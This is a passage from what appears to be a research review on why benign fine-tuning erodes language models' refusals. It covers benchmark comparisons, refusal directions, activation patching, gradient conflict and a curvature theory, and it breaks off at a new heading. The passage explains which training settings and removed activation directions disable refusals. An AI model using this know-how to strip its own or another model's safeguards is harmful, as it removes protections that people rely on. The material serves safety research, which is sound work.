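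Fraser and colleagues had already found that a model can comply with a request without writing anything very harmful. They scored the responses that complied with hate-speech prompts using Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. After Dolly training, the Mistral model's responses became more toxic on average, and their toxicity varied more. The Llama model also complied more often, but its average toxicity changed less. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, the tuned Llama model wrote a vague complaint about the economy that scored 0.04, while the Mistral model wrote actual insults that scored 0.90. SORRY-Bench's grader marked both responses as compliance.

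### Four accounts of training on school mathematics

Researchers often use the GSM8K maths problems as harmless training data, and the reported effects on safety range from negligible to severe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the share of responses graded unsafe rose from 9.39% to 11.23% for Llama-3.2-1B, from 5.11% to 6.93% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.80% to 7.03% for Qwen3-8B, but fell from 27.01% to 8.46% for Qwen3-4B. If the prompts were a random sample, the margins of error on the three rises would be between 1.5 and 2 percentage points, and only Llama-3.1-8B's rise would exceed its margin. Seth and colleagues also found only small changes after mathematics training. However, *RefusalGuard* reports substantial degradation from GSM8K, including in Llama-3.1-8B, and Alssum and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 66.0% for a Llama 2 model.

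The table compares the last of these results with the one for Llama-3.1-8B from Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier safety training | Meta's, in the released chat version | 10,000 examples, added by the researchers |
| GSM8K examples | 7,473 | 5,000 |
| Epochs | up to 5, most accurate checkpoint chosen | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| LoRA multiplier, α/r | 1 | 0.5 |
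| Batch size | usually 16 | 5 |
| Test | 1,840 prompts from four sets | average of AdvBench, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI |
| Grader | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Unsafe responses after training | 6.93% | 66.0% |

Both columns use the same grader model, so a difference between graders cannot explain the gap. The 66.0% is also unlikely to be a grading error like the one with single letters. When Alssum and colleagues mixed stored safety examples into the same maths training and kept the model's outputs on them close to the original ones, the same test gave a rate of 0.5%. That model solved 22.0% of the maths problems, nearly as many as the unprotected model's 24.8%.

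The training recipe offers no obvious explanation either. The Llama 2 run had a lower learning rate, a smaller LoRA multiplier and fewer examples, all of which should have weakened refusals less. But it also used smaller batches, which generally weakened refusals more in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. The number of epochs may also have contributed, since a run that ends after three may stop before the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in later epochs.

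Differences between the prompts explain only some of the gap. AdvBench, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI consist of plainly harmful instructions, while the set of 1,840 also includes requests for legal or medical advice, which a model can often answer without Llama Guard flagging the response. However, the larger set also contains 500 BeaverTails prompts selected because their intent was clearly harmful. Even if every unsafe response from the tuned Llama-3.1-8B had been to these 500 prompts, its unsafe rate on them would have been about 26%, far below 66.0%.

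The starting model is therefore the most likely source of most of the difference. Alssum and colleagues taught the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones that resembled them. Meta's safety training for Llama-3.1-8B was presumably much more extensive, and refusals learned from a few thousand examples may be easier to weaken. However, Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which training on GSM8K also weakened the refusals of Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B, so the generation of the model could matter as much as the amount of safety training. Running both recipes on all three starting models, with the same set of prompts, would separate these explanations.

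*RefusalGuard* and Vishnubhotla and colleagues report different results for the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts could explain the difference, since *RefusalGuard* used AdvBench, DirectHarm and a third set of harmful instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that results varied with the prompts in their own experiment. After GSM8K training, the model's unsafe rate was well below its starting level on SORRY-Bench but above it on the 500 clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts. A team that tested only on SORRY-Bench would have concluded that fine-tuning made the model safer.

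Results for Qwen3-4B conflict in a different way. When Seth and colleagues tuned it on mathematics, its refusals fell slightly, which suggests lower safety. In the GSM8K run, its unsafe responses fell by more than two thirds. Both results can be correct, because a response that neither refuses nor causes harm lowers both rates. Seth and colleagues also trained for only one epoch, while the GSM8K run used up to five.

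### Telling measurement error from a real difference

When two evaluations of a model give conflicting scores, a developer should first read some of the responses. If the responses are single letters or broken sentences, neither score measures refusals, and repeating the evaluations will not help.

If the responses are coherent, the next step is to check whether the disagreement is larger than chance would produce. If the unsafe rate is about 5% before and after training, the margin of error on the change is about 2.9 points for SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts and 2.7 points for the 500 BeaverTails prompts. The margin on the difference between the two changes is about 4 points, so a fall of 2 points on one set and a rise of 2 points on the other would be just within the range of chance. The averages that Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared are somewhat less noisy because each covers four LoRA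 settings, but they do not show how much the result would vary with the training seed. If the disagreement disappears when the developer retrains with other seeds, it came from particular training runs and does not predict how the same data will affect the next one.

Some disagreements remain after these checks because the tests measure different behaviours. For example, when Hawkins and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Hindi, its compliance rose in English and fell in Hindi. Compliance and toxicity also differ, since a model can agree to write insults and then write mild ones, so an average of the two scores would not describe either behaviour.

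Disagreement between graders is harder to classify. If two graders apply the same definition to the same response and reach different verdicts, at least one is wrong, and a person can settle it by reading the response. But both may be right if one checks whether the model complied and the other checks whether the text is dangerous. If a developer's policy forbids a category outright, such as reproducing copyrighted books, the compliance grader is the relevant one, even when it flags text that a safety classifier would rate harmless.

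## Studies of the model's internal workings

Graders see only the text of a response, but researchers who have a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes before it writes anything and see how fine-tuning changes them. Most of this work uses open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, because the companies behind the leading assistants do not give outsiders access to these numbers.

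### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. For each token it keeps a list of up to several thousand numbers, called activations, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activations to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The activations change from prompt to prompt even though the model's weights stay the same.

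A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in a space of d dimensions. To find a refusal direction, researchers record the activations h(x) at one layer and one token position for a set R of prompts that the model refuses and a set A that it answers. They then subtract one average from the other:

r = (1/|R|) Σ h(x) − (1/|A|) Σ h(x),

where the first sum runs over R and the second over A. A few dozen prompts of each kind are enough. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

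The subtraction picks up every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences of topic and tone. Many studies also sort the prompts by whether they are harmful, which gives the same sets as sorting by refusal only if the model refuses nearly all the harmful ones. Researchers therefore test a direction by altering the activations along it while the model writes. If this changes the model's refusals and altering the activations along a random direction does not, the direction has something to do with refusing.

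*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in a model's internal activations was "both necessary and sufficient for refusal" in each of the 13 open models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction made models answer harmful instructions they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The result suggested that a developer might track how fine-tuning changed a model's refusals by measuring a single quantity.

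### More than one direction

Later work found more structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by numerical optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

of n basic directions in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions affected refusal, although the effect weakened as the team added dimensions.

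Two directions at right angles may still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second one at right angles to it also weakened in later layers. They then searched for directions that met a stricter condition, that removing either one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several. However, they optimised all of them towards the same target responses, and acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

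Detecting harm and refusing a request are also partly separate. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction in the model's activations for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and another for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of different kinds of refusal. They computed a direction for each of eleven sets of prompts. Six sets concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and professional advice. The others covered requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat it as a person, two kinds of unclear request, and harmless prompts that it wrongly refuses. The cosine similarity between two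 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some directions were nearly perpendicular to each other.

The directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. Joad and colleagues strengthened each one in three models and tested 200 prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half the harmful ones and half the harmless ones. For most directions, both refusal rates rose above 90%. Most exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests, which had no effect on Qwen-7B. The wording of the refusals varied, with one direction producing moral objections, another reminders that the model is not human, and a third short expressions of confusion.

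To explain this, the team used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small set of features appeared in many kinds of refusal, and a larger number appeared in only one or a few.

With the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests. On a pool of refused prompts of all types, removing a direction computed from all eleven sets reversed between 69.5% and 87.1% of the refusals, depending on the model, while removing the safety direction reversed between 1.8% and 14.1%. Six of the eleven sets concern safety, so the low figures are hard to reconcile with the team's statement that safety refusals collapse without the safety direction.

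Geometry explains part of the mixed direction's advantage. If eleven directions all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a similarity of 0.74 with each of them. Averaging keeps what the directions share and largely cancels out what is specific to each one.

### Whether one category can fail alone

If all refusals depended on one shared signal, fine-tuning that weakened the signal would weaken refusals in every category. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, measured the additional signals specific to individual categories. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of eleven categories, matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one of nearly the same form. In one pair, one prompt asks for a plan to grow cannabis illegally and the other asks for a plan to grow tomatoes.

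Subtracting averages gave a harm direction v for each category and a general harm direction g for all of them together. The team then took away the part of v that lies along g:

u = v − (v · g)g,

with g scaled to length 1. What remains, u, is specific to the category. The team strengthened u in three models while each read a harmless instruction, and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm.

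The category-specific parts for hate and violence and for adult content made harmless instructions look harmful most often. The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation, and weak or close to zero for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

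The effect on refusals was less regular, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen2.5-7B, the part specific to hate and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the harmless instructions. The part for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will refuse most often in the categories where it recognises harm most strongly.

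Given these results, damage to the shared signal could make a model stop refusing one category while it still refuses others. Suppose a model refuses whenever the shared signal and the category's own signal add up to more than 3. A fraud prompt has a shared signal of 4 and a category signal of 0, while a hate prompt has 4 and 3. If fine-tuning halves the shared signal, the fraud prompt's total falls to 2 and the model answers it. The hate prompt's total falls from 7 to 5, so the model still refuses it.

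The older fine-tuning results fit this pattern well. Four of the five categories with little or no signal of their own (malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning) are the four in which Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning weakened refusals most. Four categories picked at random from the eleven would all be among those five only about 1.5% of the time. But the comparison was made after the fact, and the studies used different models. Park and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so nobody has tested whether a weak category-specific signal predicts a later failure. The prompts in these categories may also be milder, which could explain both results.

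### A refusal signal that survives fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied what changes inside a model when ordinary fine-tuning weakens its refusals. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as released, along with versions of each they had further safety-trained on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned all of these models on harmless instructions from Alpaca. With 100 examples, a batch size of 20 and five epochs, a full fine-tune updated the weights only 25 times.

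The table gives the share of responses to HEx-PHI prompts that GPT-4o mini graded unsafe. HEx-PHI is the set of harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. Each figure is an average of two training seeds.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
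| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

A score of 0% before fine-tuning did not protect a model from becoming less safe. The Llama model trained on 256 extra safety examples was safer than the released version before fine-tuning but less safe after it. Fine-tuning on Dolly instead of Alpaca gave similar results, as did starting from a Llama model whose safety training used direct preference optimization.

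Full fine-tuning also lowered the released Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues correctly describe the loss of ability after 100 examples as mild compared with the loss of refusals, but most developers would notice a drop of 13.6 points and change their training method. LoRA kept the score at 68.2% and preserved far more of the refusals. But after 5,000 examples, LoRA had also raised the share of unsafe responses in all six models, by more than 15 points in five of them.

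The measured loss of safety depends on the test. On StrongReject, another set of harmful prompts, the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples gave safe responses 90.5% of the time before the 100-example fine-tune and 47.0% afterwards. The released model scored 44.8%, so by this test the fine-tune only undid the extra safety training. On HEx-PHI, the model gave almost ten times as many unsafe responses after the fine-tune as the released model did.

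To see what had happened to the refusal signal, the team used a method called the logit lens. Normally a model converts its activations into token scores only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. At the position of the first response token, the team computed a margin for each layer,

m = (highest score of any refusing token) − (highest score of any complying token),

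using fixed lists of tokens that typically open a refusal or an answer. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead.

Before fine-tuning, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the end. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. Something in the model still pushed towards refusal, but it no longer determined the response.

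The logit lens only observes. To test causes, the team used activation patching, in which researchers run two versions of a model on the same prompt, copy one layer's activations from the first into the second, and let the second finish. The effect of a patch is

(m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient),

which is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 1 if it gives the recipient the donor's whole margin. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying in the other direction turned the safe model's margin negative. Patches at earlier layers had smaller effects, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layers cause the switch from refusal to compliance.

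The 96.9% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Activations after the last layer almost completely determine the first token, so copying them would restore most of the margin whichever layers were responsible for the damage. The smaller effect of patches at earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers can produce compliance even from the original model's intermediate activations. But the team patched only one token position, and later layers also use information from the positions before it, which still carried the fine-tuned model's activations.

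*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), a second patching study of Llama-3.1-8B, found the critical point at a much lower layer. Copying the complete activations at about layer 15 to 17 of 32 was enough to restore refusals, even though the layers above kept their altered weights. That experiment used LoRA and harmful training data, so it may have caused a different kind of damage. In the guard models that Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data, the internal changes were concentrated in the last third of the layers, which better fits the account of late damage.

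### How quickly refusals come back

If fine-tuning leaves the refusal signal in place, a little training should be enough to restore refusals. Guo and colleagues found that training on ten safety examples brought unsafe responses back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and that 50 safety examples did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without any further training, making each response begin with an apology cut the rate of unsafe responses from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

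Both results are consistent with a surviving signal, but also with other explanations. The repaired models may have over-refused, and the team did not test for this because it used exams rather than harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) observed over-refusal in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. When they mixed refusals and harmless answers into the training of Mistral-7B, unsafe responses fell to 1.0%, but refusals of difficult harmless prompts rose from 13.0% to 66.4%.

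The apology may work partly because text that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. It could also mislead the grader, since some graders classify harmful text as harmless when it begins with a sentence of refusal.

### Do a few outlier examples do the damage?

A competing account blames particular training examples. The gradient of an example's loss shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and training moves the weights against it. If one step of training on example z uses a learning rate η, the loss on another example z′ falls by about

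η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient. Suppose z is a harmless question with its answer and z′ is a harmful request with a compliant answer. If their gradients point in similar directions, training on z also makes the harmful answer more probable. This is the gradient-conflict explanation, under which a small number of outliers in a harmless dataset undo the safety training.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce harmful answers, though it gave none before fine-tuning. They ranked harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful answers rather than safe ones. After training on the 100 highest-ranked examples, the model gave harmful answers to 66.5% of test prompts, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 3.8% for the 100 lowest-ranked.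 When examples were ranked by similarity of activations instead, the rate was 71.0%. Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics.

The simplest version of the explanation failed even in that study. When He and colleagues ranked examples only by similarity to harmful answers, the lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked (53.1% against 46.6%). The ranking worked only when they also considered similarity to safe responses.

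Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, using this ranking and a second one from 2025. If outliers were the main cause, training on the examples with the least conflict should have left refusals nearly unchanged. The table shows the share of unsafe responses after training on 100 examples.

| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, 2024 ranking | Least conflict, 2025 ranking |
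|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

More than half the responses were unsafe in every case. Guo and colleagues also report that the examples with the most conflict did comparable damage, but give no figures. Choosing examples with little conflict usually reduced the damage, in one case by almost 29 points, so conflict affects how severe it is. Conflict cannot be the only cause, because refusals broke down with or without the outliers.

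The experiment shows that a developer cannot keep refusals intact just by finding and deleting a few bad examples. It does not show that gradients play no part, since training changes a model only through them. The 100 Alpaca examples ranked lowest for conflict may still have some. The ranking also reflects the model only at the start of training, and gradients change as the weights do.

The two studies used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, yet 100 random Alpaca examples led to 13.0% harmful answers in one and about 76% unsafe responses in the other. The studies used different starting models, prompts and graders. He et al. counted only responses with the highest harmfulness score, which lowers their figure. Outliers may well matter more in a model like Llama 2, which random examples damage less.

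*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes the decline in safety to the sum of many small changes, not to any single example, which is closer to Guo and colleagues' account. As Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights drifted steadily in directions associated with unsafe behaviour, and its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

### When the internal signals are misleading

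A developer could use these findings to monitor a fine-tune, for example by checking how far the refusal direction has turned. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether this would work by training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Some runs used only the task data, while others added 500 stored safety examples, either as responses to learn or as a reference for keeping the model's token scores close to their original values. The table gives averages over three task orders.

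| Model and training | Similarity to original refusal direction | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 1.000 | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B, safety responses added | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, original scores preserved | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety responses added | 0.827 | 1.2% |
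| Llama-3-8B, original scores preserved | 0.995 | 4.9% |

In Mistral-7B, the refusal direction turned almost as far in the safest version of the model as in the least safe one. Preserving the direction also kept the model's original behaviour, which included answering half the harmful prompts. A large turn shows that something about refusals has changed, but not whether the model now refuses more or less often.

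Training can also make a model's refusals depend less on the direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction in a Llama-3-8B model trained on safety responses. Removing it reversed only 6% of that model's refusals, compared with 71% in the version that kept its original scores. The retrained model refused through some mechanism that a single direction at one layer did not capture.

Task order also mattered. When Llama-3-8B was trained on the task data alone, its final rate of unsafe responses ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six possible orders. Science questions raised the rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the runs that ended with them averaged 47.7%. The same dataset can therefore affect the rate of unsafe responses very differently depending on what the model learned before it.

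A model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones is weak evidence of whether its refusals will hold. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of safe models and applied it to the same models after training on harmful data had removed their refusals. In most cases the classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Versions that had never had safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so this ability comes from pretraining. The logit-lens result is more specific because it concerns tokens that open a refusal, though base models also refuse some requests.

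Knowing where refusals broke down did not reliably help preserve them either. Lee and colleagues froze the layers up to the point where patching had restored refusals, then repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. Refusals again fell to almost zero in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the point where patching worked moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Freezing did help when harmful examples made up only 5% of the training data, as might happen by accident. The Llama model then still refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts.

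In the same study, Lee and colleagues checked 91,090 responses to harmful prompts both for refusing phrases and with Llama Guard. The two measures disagreed on 9,653 responses (10.6%). In 92% of these disagreements, the response contained no refusing phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Such responses became more common when the team froze layers, and about two thirds of those they examined included a legal or ethical warning. In a study of internal refusal signals, these responses would count as failures under the phrase check and successes under Llama Guard.

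### From explanation to warning

Most of these methods require the fine-tuned model. The logit lens, patching and comparisons of directions can help explain why refusals have weakened, and perhaps how to restore them, but a developer who has that model can test its refusals directly.

*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers as the freezing study, tries to give advance warning with a fragility score, computed before any fine-tuning from the activations of a model and its base version. The score measures how widely harmful and harmless prompts separate at each layer, giving more weight to later layers and less to separation along the usual refusal direction. Among the initially safe models that the team fine-tuned on harmless Alpaca examples, the one with the lowest score answered the fewest harmful prompts after 200 examples.

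In this test, the team fine-tuned only seven models, some of which may not have counted as initially safe, so a random score would have picked out the best one at least one time in seven. The score also tends to be higher for models with more layers, because it adds up contributions from every layer. Each model gets one score, regardless of the training data or whether a request involves fraud or self-harm. The experiments on task order and LoRA suggest that a score for the starting model alone could not be enough.

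Forecasting which category of request a model will stop refusing would require at least three measurements: how much each category relies on the shared signal, how fine-tuning on a particular dataset will change that signal, and how close the model already is to answering requests in each category. Park and colleagues have begun to measure the first, in three models. Researchers could test such forecasts fairly by ranking the categories on these measurements before fine-tuning, then comparing the ranking with the refusals the model loses, using new prompts and several training seeds.

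## Theories and methods for predicting the change before training

To predict how fine-tuning will affect refusals, a developer has to know how the training data will change the weights and how much refusals depend on the weights that change. Some researchers have tried to derive the effect from the mathematics of training. Others look for measurable properties of the training data that correlate with a loss of refusals.

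### From a weight change to a loss of safety

The theory comes from Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses, such as refusals of harmful requests. If θ* stands for the starting model's weights and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes, the safety loss is

L = E[log π(y | x; θ*) − log π(y | x; θ* + Δθ)],

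where π is the probability of response y to prompt x, and E is the average over safety prompts and their ideal responses.

They assume that the starting model is perfectly aligned, so its response probabilities match the ideal ones exactly. No weight change can then improve safety, and L has its minimum, zero, at the starting weights. Close to a minimum the slope is zero, so the loss depends on the square of the change:

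L ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher matrix, the average of s sᵀ, where s lists the slope of log π(y | x) with respect to each weight and y is a response sampled from the model. It measures how strongly the response probabilities change when the weights move slightly in any direction. Suppose a model has only two weights, and F is 100 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.5 between the old and new response distributions, while the same change to the second produces about 0.00005.

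Springer and colleagues argue that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in a model's weights, along which small changes have large effects. They cite a 2024 experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, which we would not expect if it moved the weights in a random direction. With n weights and d directions to which refusal is sensitive, a random change puts on average d/n of its squared length into those directions. For 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 8 million.

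### How curvature bends training towards the sensitive directions

Training follows the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and the gradient changes as the weights move. Let g be the gradient at the start and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. If training is treated as a smooth path, the weights after time t have moved by

−t g + ½ t² H g + …,

where t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, H g can have one.

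A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the effect. Safety depends only on b, with a sensitivity of λ, and the fine-tuning loss is a + c·a·b. Both weights start at zero, where the loss slopes only along a, so the initial slope gives no sign that training will change b. As a falls to −t, the slope along b becomes −ct, so training starts to increase b. After time t, b has moved by ct²/2 and the safety loss is ½λb², or λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16.

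Springer and colleagues generalise this into the Alignment Instability Condition, which holds when safety depends on a few sensitive directions, the initial gradient has almost no component along them, and the curvature pushes training into them with a strength of at least γ. Early in training, the safety loss should then grow at least as fast as γ²t⁴. A developer who checked only the initial gradient would see no danger. If the initial gradient does point into the sensitive directions, the loss grows as t², which is faster at the beginning.

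### Gaps between the theory and a forecast

The published proof does not establish the fourth-power rate because it subtracts an error term proportional to t³ from the t⁴ term, and the error term is larger when t is small. If both constants equal 1, the bound at t = 0.1 is 0.0001 minus 0.001, which is negative and rules nothing out. The rate may still be right, since the two-weight example produces it exactly, but a proof would need a tighter bound on the error.

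Perfect alignment is also a strong assumption. If the starting model is imperfect, some small weight changes make it safer, and the loss can rise or fall in proportion to t, which is a larger effect early on than one proportional to t⁴. The weaker assumption in an appendix still rules out any small change that improves safety by more than a negligible amount. The theory therefore does not cover cases like Qwen3-4B, which gave fewer unsafe responses after training on school mathematics.

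The bound's constants are also unknown. Springer and colleagues suggest that developers estimate γ before training to assess the risk, but they say the curvature calculation currently takes too much computation. The bound holds only up to some time t₀, which they do not specify. If the sensitive directions turn during training, as they expect, the curvature must also be strong enough to outweigh the turning. The derivation assumes smooth gradient descent, while most fine-tunes use small random batches and an optimiser that rescales each weight's step.

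Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness usually peaked within two epochs and then fell. A bound that applies only at the start of training is consistent with this result, but it cannot predict the peak or the state of the final checkpoint.

Some training runs show the slow start and sudden drop that fourth-power growth would produce. In the Qwen3-8B run from *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, the safety score fell only about a point while the weights drifted fastest, and most of the drop came as the drift slowed. However, a threshold would produce the same shape, and Llama-3.1-8B declined more evenly on Alpaca. Springer and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would measure L at 10, 20 and 40 steps and check whether it rises about sixteenfold with each doubling.

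Even an exact value of L would not give a refusal rate. A model that replaced "I can't help with that" with a differently worded refusal could have a large L and still refuse every request.

### The test of the overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested a related quantity, an overlap score that applies the quadratic form with F to the weight change from a finished fine-tune, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. They estimated F from 100 safe responses and trained two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of the responses to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

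| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen as risky | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
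| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the harmful data and the two sets of bad advice, and low for the first three datasets. It did not clearly separate the risky Alpaca examples from the harmless data. The risky Alpaca examples are the only ones in the lower half of the table with innocuous content, so the score failed in the case that matters most for benign fine-tuning. The score was also low for GSM8K, even though training on it raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness to 3.42. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

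The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA results for Llama are slightly below the starting score. The overlap score requires the finished weight change, so developers cannot use it as a warning before training.

### Whether safety training leaves a model sharp or flat

According to the theory, refusals are fragile because the aligned model has sharp curvature in a few directions. However, Guo and colleagues, whose experiments with 100 harmless examples appear in the previous section, report that safety training makes the geometry flatter. In their measurements, it reduced the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix by a factor of about 100 in most layers. This eigenvalue is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction.

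Part of the conflict is verbal, because Springer and colleagues' argument requires sensitivity to be concentrated in a few directions, while Guo and colleagues measured its absolute size. If training reduced the sensitivities in three directions from 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, the model would be a hundred times flatter, but its sensitivity would be just as concentrated. Guo and colleagues also found concentrated sensitivity. In their baseline model, the top direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured safety sensitivity, compared with 27.1% for science questions.

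The absolute size of F still matters for the forecast, because a hundredfold smaller F should mean a hundredfold smaller predicted loss for the same weight change. Yet training on 100 harmless examples was enough to break the refusals of the safety-trained Llama models, so their initial flatness did not protect them.

This may be because Guo and colleagues estimated F using slopes for fixed refusals from the same dataset that had taught the model to refuse. In a simple two-way choice where the model refuses with probability p, the squared slope is (1 − p)². Raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the squared slope a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 0.0025, but cuts the true Fisher value, p(1 − p), only about fivefold. The measured flattening could therefore partly reflect how well the model had learned those particular refusals.

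Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the top safety eigenvalue in part of the last layer 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues interpret this sharpening as the weakness that makes refusals fail. But in the two-way example, a fall in p from 0.95 to 0.83 would produce the same 11-fold rise, so the sharpening could be a result of weaker refusals instead of their cause. Weaker refusals can't explain all the changes, because curvature kept falling in the middle layers. Estimating F from the models' own responses to new harmful prompts would help show whether the sharpening is a cause or a result.

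### Scoring training examples for risk

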